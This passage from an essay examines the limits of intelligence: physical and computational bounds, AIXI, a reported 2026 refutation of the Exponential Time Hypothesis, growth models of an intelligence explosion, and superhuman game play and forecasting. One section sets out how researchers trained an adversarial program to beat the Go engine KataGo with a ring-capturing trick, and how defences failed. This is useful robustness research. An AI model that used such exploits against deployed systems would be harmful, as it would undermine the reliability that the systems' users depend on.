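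Deutsch acknowledges these limits. He told Patel that by "any" program he means any program, leaving aside limits of speed and memory, and that some travelling-salesman problems (finding the shortest route through a list of cities) would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. But he argues that people don't have to work by hand. He quotes Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I", and a computer helps much more than a pencil does.

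This works for arithmetic, but it is less clear that it works for understanding. A LessWrong commenter points out that Einstein's pencil helped because the important points ended up back in his head, where he could reason with them. If a computer takes a trillion steps and prints a result, its owner may have no idea why the result is true. Often there is a shortcut, such as a short proof or a general law. Deutsch in effect assumes that there always is one, or at least that every explanation can be split into pieces that people can understand, but universality doesn't guarantee that. If the shortest explanation of something ran to a trillion steps, a machine could check it, but nobody would live long enough to follow it.

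*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) makes the same point about memory. People can hold about seven items in mind at once. A machine that could hold a trillion would seem to them to have no limit, and in practice they would not understand some of its explanations, even if they could with infinite time.

Whether people can add speed and memory to themselves depends on whether tools count. *The Intelligence Explosion Revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) distinguishes an individual's cognitive capacity from techne, the ability to solve problems with the help of tools and other means. Human techne has improved enormously over history, while individual intelligence has hardly changed. Deutsch expects that whatever technology lets a computer think faster than a brain could also be used to speed up the brain. Nobody knows how to do this yet, and Patel doubted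 that it would be easy.

People are also limited by how fast they can exchange information with their tools. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) lists three constraints that shape human minds: limited time, limited computation and limited communication. The limit on communication makes it harder to draw on computation elsewhere, since a faster computer doesn't make its owner read faster.

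If people overcame all this and someone came to think a million times faster than anyone does today, that person would be a superintelligence by the usual definition. So the possibility of adding speed and memory is no argument that superintelligence can't exist, though some superintelligences might have started out as people.

### The best use of a fixed amount of computation

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who led work at OpenAI on training models with human feedback, considers the limits of intelligence in terms of resources. In the interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel asked him whether intelligence has an upper bound. Christiano thought this was a bit like asking whether strength has an upper bound, and that the answer depends on what you hold fixed.

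He thinks of a system as an input-output function, which specifies what the system does in response to anything it might encounter. If neither the computation nor the length of the function's description is limited, functions can be arbitrarily smart and there is probably no smartest one. If the amount of computation is fixed, say at 10⁴⁰ operations, there are only finitely many possible sets of operations, so for any given notion of "best", one of them is best or several tie.

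He also considers a little box with a fixed goal, somewhere in the universe. Some behaviour would serve that goal best, so in this sense intelligence has an upper bound. But working out that behaviour would almost certainly involve something like simulating every universe the box might be in, which would be so slow that no physical system could reach the bound.

Deutsch and Christiano can both be right, because Deutsch is concerned with what a system could understand given all the time and memory it needs, and Christiano with how well a system can do with a limited amount of computation. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second (estimates vary by several orders of magnitude), it performs about 2.5 × 10²⁴ in an eighty-year life. Christiano's figure of 10⁴⁰ operations is about four million billion times that. His answer doesn't cover how much better the best use of 10⁴⁰ operations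 would be than what people do with theirs, and having more operations available isn't enough to know how to use them well.

### What follows for forecasts

If Deutsch is right, machines and people don't differ in kind, and people could in principle understand anything a machine discovered, although it might take them longer than they have. The popular comparison between people and ants is then misleading, because an ant will never understand a motorway, however long it has.

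Most forecasts of superintelligence don't require a difference in kind between human and machine intelligence. Deutsch's argument doesn't rule out a speed explosion, for example, and speed alone could matter a lot. A machine that reasoned as well as a good researcher, but a million times faster, would do a year's thinking in about half a minute.

Deutsch's view matters more for the timing of AI. He guesses that any true AI would be a person, a general-purpose explainer, and that it would arrive in a jump from something much less powerful. On this view, chatbots that get better at imitating people are not getting closer to thinking, and forecasters can't use their test scores to predict when the jump will happen. His guess is tentative and rests on his knowing of no plausible argument for intermediate levels.

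A jump of this kind could make the change more abrupt. The missing program would run on whatever computers existed when somebody found it. If those computers were already fast and plentiful, the first artificial explainer could run in many copies from the start, each thinking much faster than any human.

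## Ceilings set by physics, computation and logic, and what they do to forecasts

An artificial explainer running in many fast copies would still be a physical computer, so the laws of physics and the theorems of logic and computer science would limit what it could do. Some of these limits are as well established as anything in science, and they rule out a machine that knows everything or can do anything. A forecaster also needs to know how far the limits are above human ability, and how a growth curve changes when it reaches one.

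### Limits on matter and energy

Nothing carries information faster than light, which travels about 300,000 kilometres a second. This limits how large a machine can be while still acting as a single mind. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second, so they take about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres long. Light covers 450 kilometres in that time. A machine 450 kilometres across could therefore send a signal from one side to the other in the same time as a brain, but a machine that spanned the Earth could not, since a signal along the surface to the far side would take at least 67 milliseconds. The speed of light doesn't limit how many separate minds there can be.

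In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information gives off heat. Erasing one bit (a single 0 or 1) releases at least $kT \ln 2$ joules, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature this comes to

$$1.38 \times 10^{-23} \times 300 \times 0.693 \approx 2.9 \times 10^{-21} \text{ joules}$$

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. With that much power, a computer working at Landauer's bound could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

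Estimates of the brain's computation mostly run from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, with 10¹⁵ as a common middle figure. Operations aren't directly comparable to erased bits, because one operation on long numbers can erase many bits. Suppose each operation erases 1,000. A brain doing 10¹⁵ operations a second then erases 10¹⁸ bits a second, and the bound would allow about 7,000 times as many on the same power. At 10¹⁷ operations a second, it would still allow about 70 times as many. So the brain is probably well short of the bound, although nobody knows by how much.

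Landauer's bound applies to erasing information, and computing doesn't require any erasing. A reversible computer, which never discards information, could avoid the bound in principle, but engineers have yet to build one that competes with ordinary chips. A machine in a colder place, such as deep space, would need less energy to erase each bit. For an ordinary computer on Earth, the bound does constrain very large computations. Christiano's example of 10⁴⁰ operations would take about 2.9 × 10¹⁹ joules even at one erased bit per operation, or roughly a quarter of the electricity the world generates in a year.

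Two other limits are much further away. Hans Bremermann combined Einstein's $E = mc^2$ with quantum mechanics in the 1960s and concluded that a kilogram of matter can process at most $c^2/h$, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰, bits a second ($h$ is Planck's constant). Jacob Bekenstein found in 1981 that a sphere of radius $R$ containing energy $E$ can hold at most

$$\frac{2\pi R E}{\hbar c \ln 2} \text{ bits}$$

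where $\hbar$ is $h/2\pi$. A kilogram of matter in a sphere of radius 10 centimetres can therefore hold at most about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. A one-terabyte disk holds about 8 × 10¹². Heat, cost and materials will stop engineers long before either of these limits does.

### What no program can do

In the 1936 paper that introduced his universal machine, Turing also proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. The proof supposes that someone has written such a tester and derives a contradiction:

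1. Write a program D that takes another program's code as its input. D uses the tester to find out whether that program would stop if it were given its own code.
2. If the tester answers "it stops", D runs forever. If the tester answers "it runs forever", D stops.
3. Now give D its own code. Whatever the tester answers about D, D does the opposite, so the tester is wrong.

A general tester would be very useful because it would settle many open mathematical questions. For example, a short program can search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. It stops only if Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742, is false. The tester would settle the conjecture by determining whether the program ever stops.

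Turing's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but it doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. Many programs obviously stop, and mathematicians may yet prove Goldbach's conjecture. Likewise, an AI system checking its successor's code can't have a test that works for all possible code, but it can write the successor so that the important properties are easy to prove, as engineers already do for some safety-critical software.

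Kurt Gödel had proved a related result in 1931. If a program can list a consistent set of axioms, and those axioms are strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, then there are statements about whole numbers that they can neither prove nor refute. So no machine or person can have a complete set of axioms for mathematics. Mathematicians can always add axioms, but the larger set will also leave some statements undecided.

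Gödel's unprovable statement is true only if the axioms are consistent, and people, like machines, have no general way to see whether they are. This weakens the argument, made by some philosophers, that people can do what machines can't because people can see that the statement is true. The physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer can simulate. Genewein and colleagues cite this as a dissent from the widely accepted assumption that a computer could simulate any physical process. Unless Penrose is right, these limits apply to both brains and machines, and give no reason to think that people are close to the highest intelligence possible.

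### Wiedermann's argument

The computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann tried to use limits of this kind to argue against superintelligence itself. His argument depends on the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts the problems that no program can solve into levels of difficulty. The halting problem is on the first level, because a program stops if there is *some* step at which it stops. A problem on the second level, called Σ₂, has the form "there is some *x* such that for every *y*…". An example is whether a program stops on only finitely many inputs, which is true if there is some input *x* such that the program doesn't stop on any later input *y*.

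Wiedermann models minds as systems that interact with the world and change over time, which he says makes them more powerful than ordinary Turing machines. He argues that human-level intelligence, in this formal sense, has an upper bound at Σ₂, and he calls anything above the human level superintelligence. The difficulty of some problems in Σ₂ grows faster than any computable function, so even exponential growth in computing power won't solve them. He concludes that such growth won't produce superintelligence.

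The weakness of Wiedermann's argument is in what it counts as superintelligence. It counts against a machine that solves uncomputable problems, but forecasts of superintelligence don't need such a machine. A machine could do the work of every living scientist a thousand times faster and with fewer mistakes without moving up the hierarchy. Every question about who wins at chess is computable, because chess has finitely many positions, yet chess programs are still far better than people. The same goes for anything a person or a company does in a limited time. Also, people don't necessarily reach an upper bound on human intelligence, and nobody can say of every program whether it stops.

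### AIXI, the top of the Legg-Hutter scale

Hutter defined AIXI, the agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, by what it does at each moment:

1. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world. The hypotheses start with the same weights as in the Legg-Hutter score, which halve with every extra binary digit.
2. After each observation, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so that hypotheses which predicted the observation badly lose weight to those which predicted it well.
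3. It looks ahead through the possible futures, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward under the current weights.

AIXI needs no separate rule for when to explore. If trying something unfamiliar is likely to reveal how to get more reward later, the calculation in step 3 already favours it. No agent gets more reward than AIXI on the weighted average across environments, though other agents can get more in particular environments.

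Suppose the world is a fixed program that prints zeros and ones, and the method has to predict each next digit. It guesses the digit predicted by the programs with more total weight, so each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The correct program is never eliminated. If it is 20 digits long, its weight is 2⁻²⁰, so the total weight, which starts at no more than 1, can never fall below 2⁻²⁰. The total can therefore halve at most 20 times, and the method makes at most 20 mistakes, however long the sequence is.

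Genewein and colleagues describe this as the best data efficiency any system can have, on average over all computable environments. Even AIXI still needs some data. For example, it can't determine which of two unmarked buttons brings the reward without pressing one.

AIXI is incomputable because of the halting problem. To work out the weights, a computer would have to determine which programs eventually produce the observations made so far, but it can't determine whether a program that has printed nothing yet ever will. Better approximations need more computation, and Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force versions need computing power to grow very rapidly for intelligence to improve steadily. AIXI also can't represent a world that contains AIXI, because it covers only computable environments and isn't computable itself. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2025 extension of the theory that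 addresses this.

Any real machine will therefore fall short of AIXI, and how far depends on its computing power and how well its designers use that power.

### Hard problems, and a conjecture that fell

Many problems are computable but might take longer than the age of the universe to solve. Computer scientists call a problem easy if some program solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The class P contains the easy yes-or-no problems. The class NP contains all yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check easily. Most experts think some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it.

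Even if they are right, the limit concerns the worst case. Finding the shortest route through a set of places is a standard hard problem, in the sense that a fast method for it would give fast methods for every problem in NP. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a large example. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. By June, researchers had shown that no tour could be more than 69 units shorter, which is less than a hundredth of one percent. Helsgaun's tour was already enough for anyone who only wanted a good route. Proving that it was the shortest took until May 2004, fourteen months after he found it, and used the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer.

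Researchers have also relied on conjectured limits. The best known is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns a problem called 3-SAT, which can be described with $n$ on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule involves at most three switches, such as "switch 1 is on or switch 2 is off". The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches obeys all the rules. Trying every setting takes $2^n$ steps. According to the ETH, every method needs at least about $2^{cn}$ steps on the hardest cases, for some fixed $c$ above zero. Researchers have used the ETH in hundreds of papers to argue that other problems have no fast solution.

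On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the ETH false, and Anthropic released its own paper soon after. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both companies' algorithms as

$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

where the $O$ stands for an unknown constant multiplier. If that constant is 1, the exponent is about 0.71$n$ for a million switches, 0.63$n$ for a trillion and 0.36$n$ for 10¹⁰⁰. It eventually falls below any fixed fraction of $n$, which is what refutes the hypothesis.

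*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's methods using a puzzle about switches. If 100 switches formed two groups of 50 with no rule connecting them, a computer could count the valid settings of each group and multiply the two counts. Hard puzzles don't split this way, so the method gradually changes the rules to reach points where the puzzle nearly does. As the rules change, the count follows a curve simple enough to reconstruct from a few of these points, and the computer can trace that curve back to the count for the original puzzle.

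The small example has three switches and two rules, "1 or 2" and "2 or 3". The curve is $5 - 2T$, where $T$ is the dial's position. At $T = 1$ the puzzle splits and the count is 3. The slope is −2, so the count at $T = 0$ must be 5, which matches the number of switch settings, out of eight, that obey both rules.

The evidence that the ETH is false is strong. The proof assistant Lean has checked a version of OpenAI's proof with a slightly weaker bound, which still refutes the hypothesis. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, calls the hypothesis "toast", though its author had not verified the proof himself. The post also links to shorter proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported another simpler refutation. Brunner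 and colleagues treat the hypothesis as refuted.

Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT agreed to examine OpenAI's proof, but Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports their written statement that nobody should take their participation as a certification. In early December, Eurasia Review still described the results as claims.

The refutation makes almost no practical difference so far. Dias and Lima calculate that if the hidden constant were 3, OpenAI's general bound would beat trying every setting only for puzzles with more than about 10¹²⁶ switches. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. They also traced the constants through part of the proof. For puzzles with a few rules per switch, it guarantees a gain only when the number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential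 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) finds, under a simplified model of the computation required, that no algorithm of that general design gives a gain on 3-SAT puzzles with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches. OpenAI said in a statement that practical improvements would need "significant further research" (The Tribune, *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*).

P versus NP remains open, and Brunner and colleagues show that many results that depended on the ETH still hold, with slightly weaker bounds, under a 1990 conjecture called the Satisfiability Hypothesis. That conjecture rules out a running time of $2^{n^{0.99}}$, for example, and the new algorithms are slower than that when $n$ is large enough.

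It would have been wrong to cite the ETH in 2025 as a permanent limit on machines, but the mistake would not have affected any prediction about what machines can do with realistically sized puzzles.

### Whether the limits rule out particular feats

Genewein and colleagues list most of these limits, along with practical ones such as the time experiments take and the imprecision of measurements, which makes chaotic systems hard to predict. They conclude that the limits "do not easily allow for making predictions" about whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as simulate a whole human brain or cure ageing.

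To rule out a feat, one has to show that it requires more than a limit permits. For brain simulation, this depends on how much detail the simulation needs. Physics is no obstacle if 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough, but the energy needed could be enormous if the simulation must follow every molecule. Nobody knows how much computation it would take to find a cure for ageing, so there is no figure to compare with Landauer's bound.

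Chalmers's reason for thinking that people are nowhere near the limits is that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach an upper bound so recently. This seems right, and the brain's energy figures point the same way. A 20-watt organ that has to fit through a birth canal and grow from food is unlikely to be the best computer that physics allows. However, machines might stall at a nearer obstacle that has nothing to do with physics. Ord lists six places where an intelligence explosion could level off:

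- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner has to run experiments, and can lose a game that is stacked against it.
- **Resources.** The solar system has one star out of some 200 billion in the galaxy, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
- **The kind of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far below the physical limits.
- **The kind of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may be far below the best use of the same computing power.
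- **Training data.** The available data contain little about some subjects, especially things that people can't put into words.
- **The starting AI.** The first system in the chain may have flaws that stop progress before any of the other limits matter.

Only the limits on intelligence and resources come from physics and logic. Ord points out that forecasters sometimes assume an intelligence explosion would continue to the limits of intelligence itself, and then treat the resulting AI as perfectly rational. An explosion that stopped at the limits of neural networks could produce a far less capable AI.

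### A ceiling in a growth model

Models of an intelligence explosion usually start from one equation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

$A$ is the capability of AI systems, $t$ is time and $k$ sets the overall speed. The exponent $r$ determines how strongly capability feeds back into progress. Each time $A$ doubles, the rate of improvement grows by a factor of $2^r$. If $r$ is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. If $r$ is exactly 1, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. If $r$ is above 1, growth is hyperbolic. Each doubling then takes less time than the last, and the curve has a vertical asymptote, which means it goes to infinity at a finite date.

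Suppose $A$ starts at 1 and $k$ is 1. With $r = 2$ the solution is $A = 1/(1 - t)$, and with $r = 1$ it is $A = e^t$. The table shows how many years capability would take to reach ceilings of various heights.

| Height of the ceiling | Exponential growth (r = 1) | Mildly hyperbolic (r = 1.2) | Strongly hyperbolic (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 3.7 | 0.999 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 4.7 | 0.999999 |
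| No ceiling | never infinite | infinite at 5 | infinite at 1 |

Raising the ceiling from 10 to 1,000 adds 4.6 years to the climb when growth is exponential, but only 36 days when $r = 2$. A forecaster who expects strongly hyperbolic growth can therefore be wrong about the ceiling by a factor of a hundred and still be nearly right about the date. The closer $r$ is to 1, the more the ceiling affects the date. The height of the ceiling also determines what people would be dealing with afterwards, which could be a tool somewhat better than its makers or something beyond their control.

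Growth would probably slow gradually near a ceiling rather than stop abruptly, but this makes little difference to the result. Multiplying the right-hand side by $(1 - A/K)$, where $K$ is the ceiling, makes growth fade out as $A$ approaches $K$. With $r = 2$, capability then reaches half its ceiling after 1.02 years if the ceiling is 10, and after 1.005 years if it is 1,000.

Besides a ceiling on the level of capability, Ord considers two limits on its growth. A limit on the yearly increase turns the curve into a straight line, and a limit on the yearly percentage increase turns it into an exponential. In both cases capability can keep rising indefinitely, but the curve no longer has a vertical asymptote.

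### What r might be

Economists' models make $r$ depend on two opposing effects. In the version Ord sets out, AI systems do all the research, the supply of computers is fixed, and $A$ is how efficiently the systems use them. Then

$$r = 1 + \lambda - \beta$$

Better efficiency gives the project more AI researchers, and $\lambda$ measures how much that helps. It is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. The other term, $\beta$, measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Growth is hyperbolic if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. Ord notes that this is strictly a model of an efficiency explosion, since the number of researchers grows but their intelligence does not.

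Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much research a given computer can do on those tasks. Neither kind of improvement is enough alone. Improving only efficiency leaves research held up by the tasks that only people can do, while improving only capability means the same computers have to cover more tasks.

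In Tadepalli's model, a self-sustaining explosion occurs only if the returns on capability and efficiency are both above 1, meaning that doubling research effort more than doubles what it improves. He estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both intervals extend below 1, and an explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations.

I would not put much weight on the 49%, because the model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, and published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. His more useful result is that the evidence is compatible with growth on either side of the line.

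Better data may not settle whether a growth curve has a vertical asymptote. Ord shows that the answer depends on how progress responds to capability at arbitrarily high levels. With $dA/dt = A\log A$, for example, growth is faster than exponential, but $A$ doesn't reach infinity in finite time. Measurements over a limited range can't distinguish this curve from one that does have an asymptote without assumptions about what happens outside that range.

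### Generation time

These equations assume that improvements feed back into research continuously, but a person or an AI system has to design, train and deploy each new system before it can improve anything. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

If each generation in the strongly hyperbolic case takes three months, capability rises by a quarter of $A^2$ per generation. This is the increase the equation would give if the rate stayed fixed for those three months.

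| Years | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 19 | about 3,200 | about 2.6 million |

The continuous equation gives infinite capability after one year, but with three-month generations, capability has less than quadrupled by then. Growth later becomes very fast, but capability never becomes infinite, because any finite period has time for only a finite number of generations, and each adds a finite amount. The same holds for any minimum generation time, even a minute.

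A vertical asymptote requires infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time, so the generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough. Halving it each time is enough, as in Yudkowsky's speed explosion. But if the generations take one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, and there is no asymptote however much each generation adds. If the generation time shrinks slightly faster, so that the total is finite, even tiny improvements produce an asymptote, provided they add up without limit.

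Ord thinks the time between generations of AI is very unlikely to shrink to nearly zero. AI systems can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but that alone probably can't improve them for long. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to the machines that make today's most advanced chips could take decades. Physical work takes time even if thinking becomes very fast. Genewein and colleagues describe a scenario from a 2012 paper by Hutter, in which digital minds live in a virtual world and keep adding computing power. As they speed up, they might notice only that the physical world seems to slow down. To minds running a million times faster than people, a chip factory built in three years would seem to take three million.

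Ord thinks that if there is a minimum generation time, an explosion could plausibly go through several phases. At first, human researchers drive exponential growth. As AI takes over the research, generations get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, and eventually it levels off under a ceiling.

An infinite value in a model also doesn't always mean infinite intelligence. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If the system became perfectly reliable on some set of tasks, this average would become infinite, while its success rate would only reach 100%. He thinks the same could happen to a widely used measure from the research organisation METR, the length of task an AI completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A system could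 have an infinite score on those tasks and still be worse than people at other things.

The process can still be fast without the asymptote. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

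## How far machines have gone beyond people in games, forecasting and persuasion

The limits set by physics and logic are mostly far above the human brain, but they don't show how much better than people anything could be at a particular task. A task's headroom is the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance. Noughts and crosses has none, because any attentive adult plays it perfectly. For harder tasks, researchers can look at how well machines perform.

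A machine can have a large lead over people only if people were far from the best possible performance. A small lead could mean that people are already close to the best possible performance, that people and machines both lack information they would need to do better, or that the machine is still weak. More data should help if information was missing, and a better machine should help if the old one was weak. If neither helps for years, the best possible performance is probably near the human level, though only a proof would make this certain.

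### Games with a known ceiling

In 2007, after 18 years of work, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta solved checkers by showing that the game ends in a draw when both sides play perfectly. So no machine, however intelligent, can beat a checkers player who makes no mistakes. Marion Tinsley, probably the best human player ever, came close. He lost fewer than ten serious games in more than forty years, two of them to Schaeffer's program.

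Computers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, though nobody has solved the full game. In the late 1970s Ken Thompson of Bell Labs did this for king and queen against king and rook. Textbooks treated this four-piece ending as a routine win for the queen, but Walter Browne, a grandmaster and several times US champion, played it well short of perfectly against Thompson's program. He bet that he could win within 50 moves from a position where perfect play needed 31, and failed at the first attempt. After studying the ending, he tried again and won on the fiftieth move.

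In games of chance, even a perfect player often loses. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues, also at Alberta, came very close to solving a two-player form of poker called heads-up limit hold'em. On average, even a perfect opponent could win only about a thousandth of the larger compulsory bet per hand from their program. The program still loses many hands because it can't control the cards.

### Ratings in chess and Go

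Chess players compare strength with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is $d$ points higher than another's, the expected score per game (a win counts 1 and a draw ½) is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A 200-point lead in Elo rating gives an expected score of 0.76, and a 400-point lead gives 0.91. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest human rating ever, 2882, in 2014. The best chess engines are rated above 3600 on the lists kept by engine testers. These ratings come mostly from games between engines, so the two scales match only loosely. Taken at face value, a 750-point lead means that Carlsen at his best would score about 1.3 points in 100 games against the engine.

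Handicaps give a rough measure of how far chess programs have surpassed people. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* reports that when computers first beat the world champion, in 1997, a head start of one pawn was enough to give people the advantage again, and that the machines' lead has since grown to about 2.4 pawns. The lead may be larger in fast games, where a program that starts without a knight (worth about three pawns) has beaten grandmasters. So the best human play is at least a few pawns short of perfect.

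Doubling a chess engine's computing time usually adds about 50 to 100 points, and less when the engine is already very strong. At 70 points per doubling, a 750-point lead is equivalent to nearly eleven doublings, or about 1,700 times the computation.

Andy Jones (2021) measured the same relationship between computation and strength up to perfect play. He trained programs to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He used boards small enough for a solver to play perfectly. Strength rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in computation, so a program with twice its opponent's computation won about two games in three. On each of the smaller boards, strength then stopped rising because the programs had reached perfect play.

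The gap in Go is larger than in chess. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. In 2017 DeepMind rated that version at 3,739 and its successor AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing against itself, at 5,185. The best human players were rated about 3,600 on a similar scale. A gap of 1,500 points would mean that a person wins one game in several thousand. In January 2018 Ke Jie, then one of the strongest players, lost to a program from the Chinese company Tencent despite a two-stone head start.

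Go masters had studied the game for centuries, with professional schools and large prizes, and they were still nowhere near the best possible play. Long practice by many clever people is therefore weak evidence that a task leaves little room for improvement.

### A superhuman program that amateurs can beat

A rating is an average over the opponents that a player usually meets, so a highly rated player can still lose most of its games to an unusual opponent. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a free Go program much stronger than any person. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

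In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacking program got KataGo to build a ring-shaped group, then slowly surrounded it. KataGo apparently evaluated such rings as safe, and didn't defend them until it was too late. The attacker otherwise played poorly enough for amateurs to beat it. But Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned its method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without help from a computer.

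Gleave, Pelrine and colleagues tested three defences in 2024. They trained KataGo on examples of the attack, trained it against a series of new attackers, and replaced the type of neural network. These defences helped against known attacks, but new attackers trained against each improved program still won 91%, 81% and 78% of games respectively. Most of the new attacks also used rings.

The attack shows that it is possible to play better than KataGo too, because a perfect player wouldn't lose a won game this way. It also shows that the phrase "superhuman at Go" is less clear than it seems, because KataGo beats every professional in normal play but misjudges a kind of position that an average club player would get right.

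### Chaos

Go programs can see the whole board, but forecasters have to work with imperfect measurements. In a chaotic system, small errors in the measurements grow exponentially. If an error doubles every two days, an initial error $e_0$ grows to $e_0 \times 2^{t/2}$ after $t$ days. Suppose a forecast is useless once the error reaches some size $E$. It then lasts for

$$t = 2\log_2\frac{E}{e_0} \text{ days}$$

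Measuring ten times more accurately divides $e_0$ by ten, which adds $2\log_2 10 \approx 6.6$ days to the forecast range. A thousandfold improvement adds only 20 days. With the same measurements and a perfect model, a more intelligent forecaster could not predict any further ahead.

In weather, the standard example, forecasts become random about 15 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The real atmosphere is harder to predict than the formula implies, because errors in small eddies double much faster than errors in large storms. However, the true limit may be further away than people have assumed. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim used an AI weather model to work backwards from what had happened to the starting conditions that would have given the best forecast. With those conditions, the model had some skill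 more than 30 days ahead. This is only a hint of a longer limit, because nobody could have known the conditions at the time and the model may smooth out the small errors that spoil real forecasts.

Chaos also leaves some things about a system predictable. A forecaster can't say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but can be confident that July will be warmer than January.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

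People's lives may be hard to predict for other reasons. The sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues tested how well they can be predicted, using data from a study that followed thousands of American children from birth. They gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, covering the years up to age nine. The teams predicted six outcomes at age fifteen: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the family was short of money or had been evicted, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken job training. The researchers released the age-fifteen outcomes for half of the families and scored the predictions on others.

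They measured accuracy with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the true outcome, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the average outcome in the training data. Perfect predictions score 1, and a model that gives every family the average scores about 0. The best entry reached 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for grades. For the other four outcomes the best score was between 0.03 and 0.06. An $R^2$ of 0.2 sounds respectable, but it reduces the typical error (its root mean square) by only about 11%.

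The organisers' simple baseline used four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, and a measure, taken when the child was nine, of the outcome or something close to it. The best entries, many of which used complicated machine learning, were only slightly better than the baseline.

Weak machines can explain part of this result, since about 2,100 families is not many to learn from when there are 13,000 variables. But missing information was probably a big part of it. Ian Lundberg, Salganik and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions had gone wrong, and found important influences that the surveys had missed and events that happened after age nine. A superintelligence with the same data wouldn't know about those either, though it might do better if it could interview the families itself.

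### Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

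*AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI overtakes people by a wide margin only where human limitations matter a lot, as slowness does in chess. It predicts that many other areas have a high "irreducible error", meaning error that nobody can avoid because the events themselves are partly random, and that people are already close to that limit. In slides with the same title, Narayanan separates limits of computation from intrinsic limits and limits of knowledge, and maintains that most tasks aren't like chess.

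Forecasting contests supported them at the time. Every quarter, the forecasting platform Metaculus matched a team of its professional forecasters against a team of the best bots. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists the bots' scores relative to the professionals, where zero would be a tie. The bots lost every quarter and were falling further behind, scoring −11.3 and −8.9 in the second half of 2024, then −17.7 and −20.0 in the first half of 2025.

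### Forecasting contests in 2026

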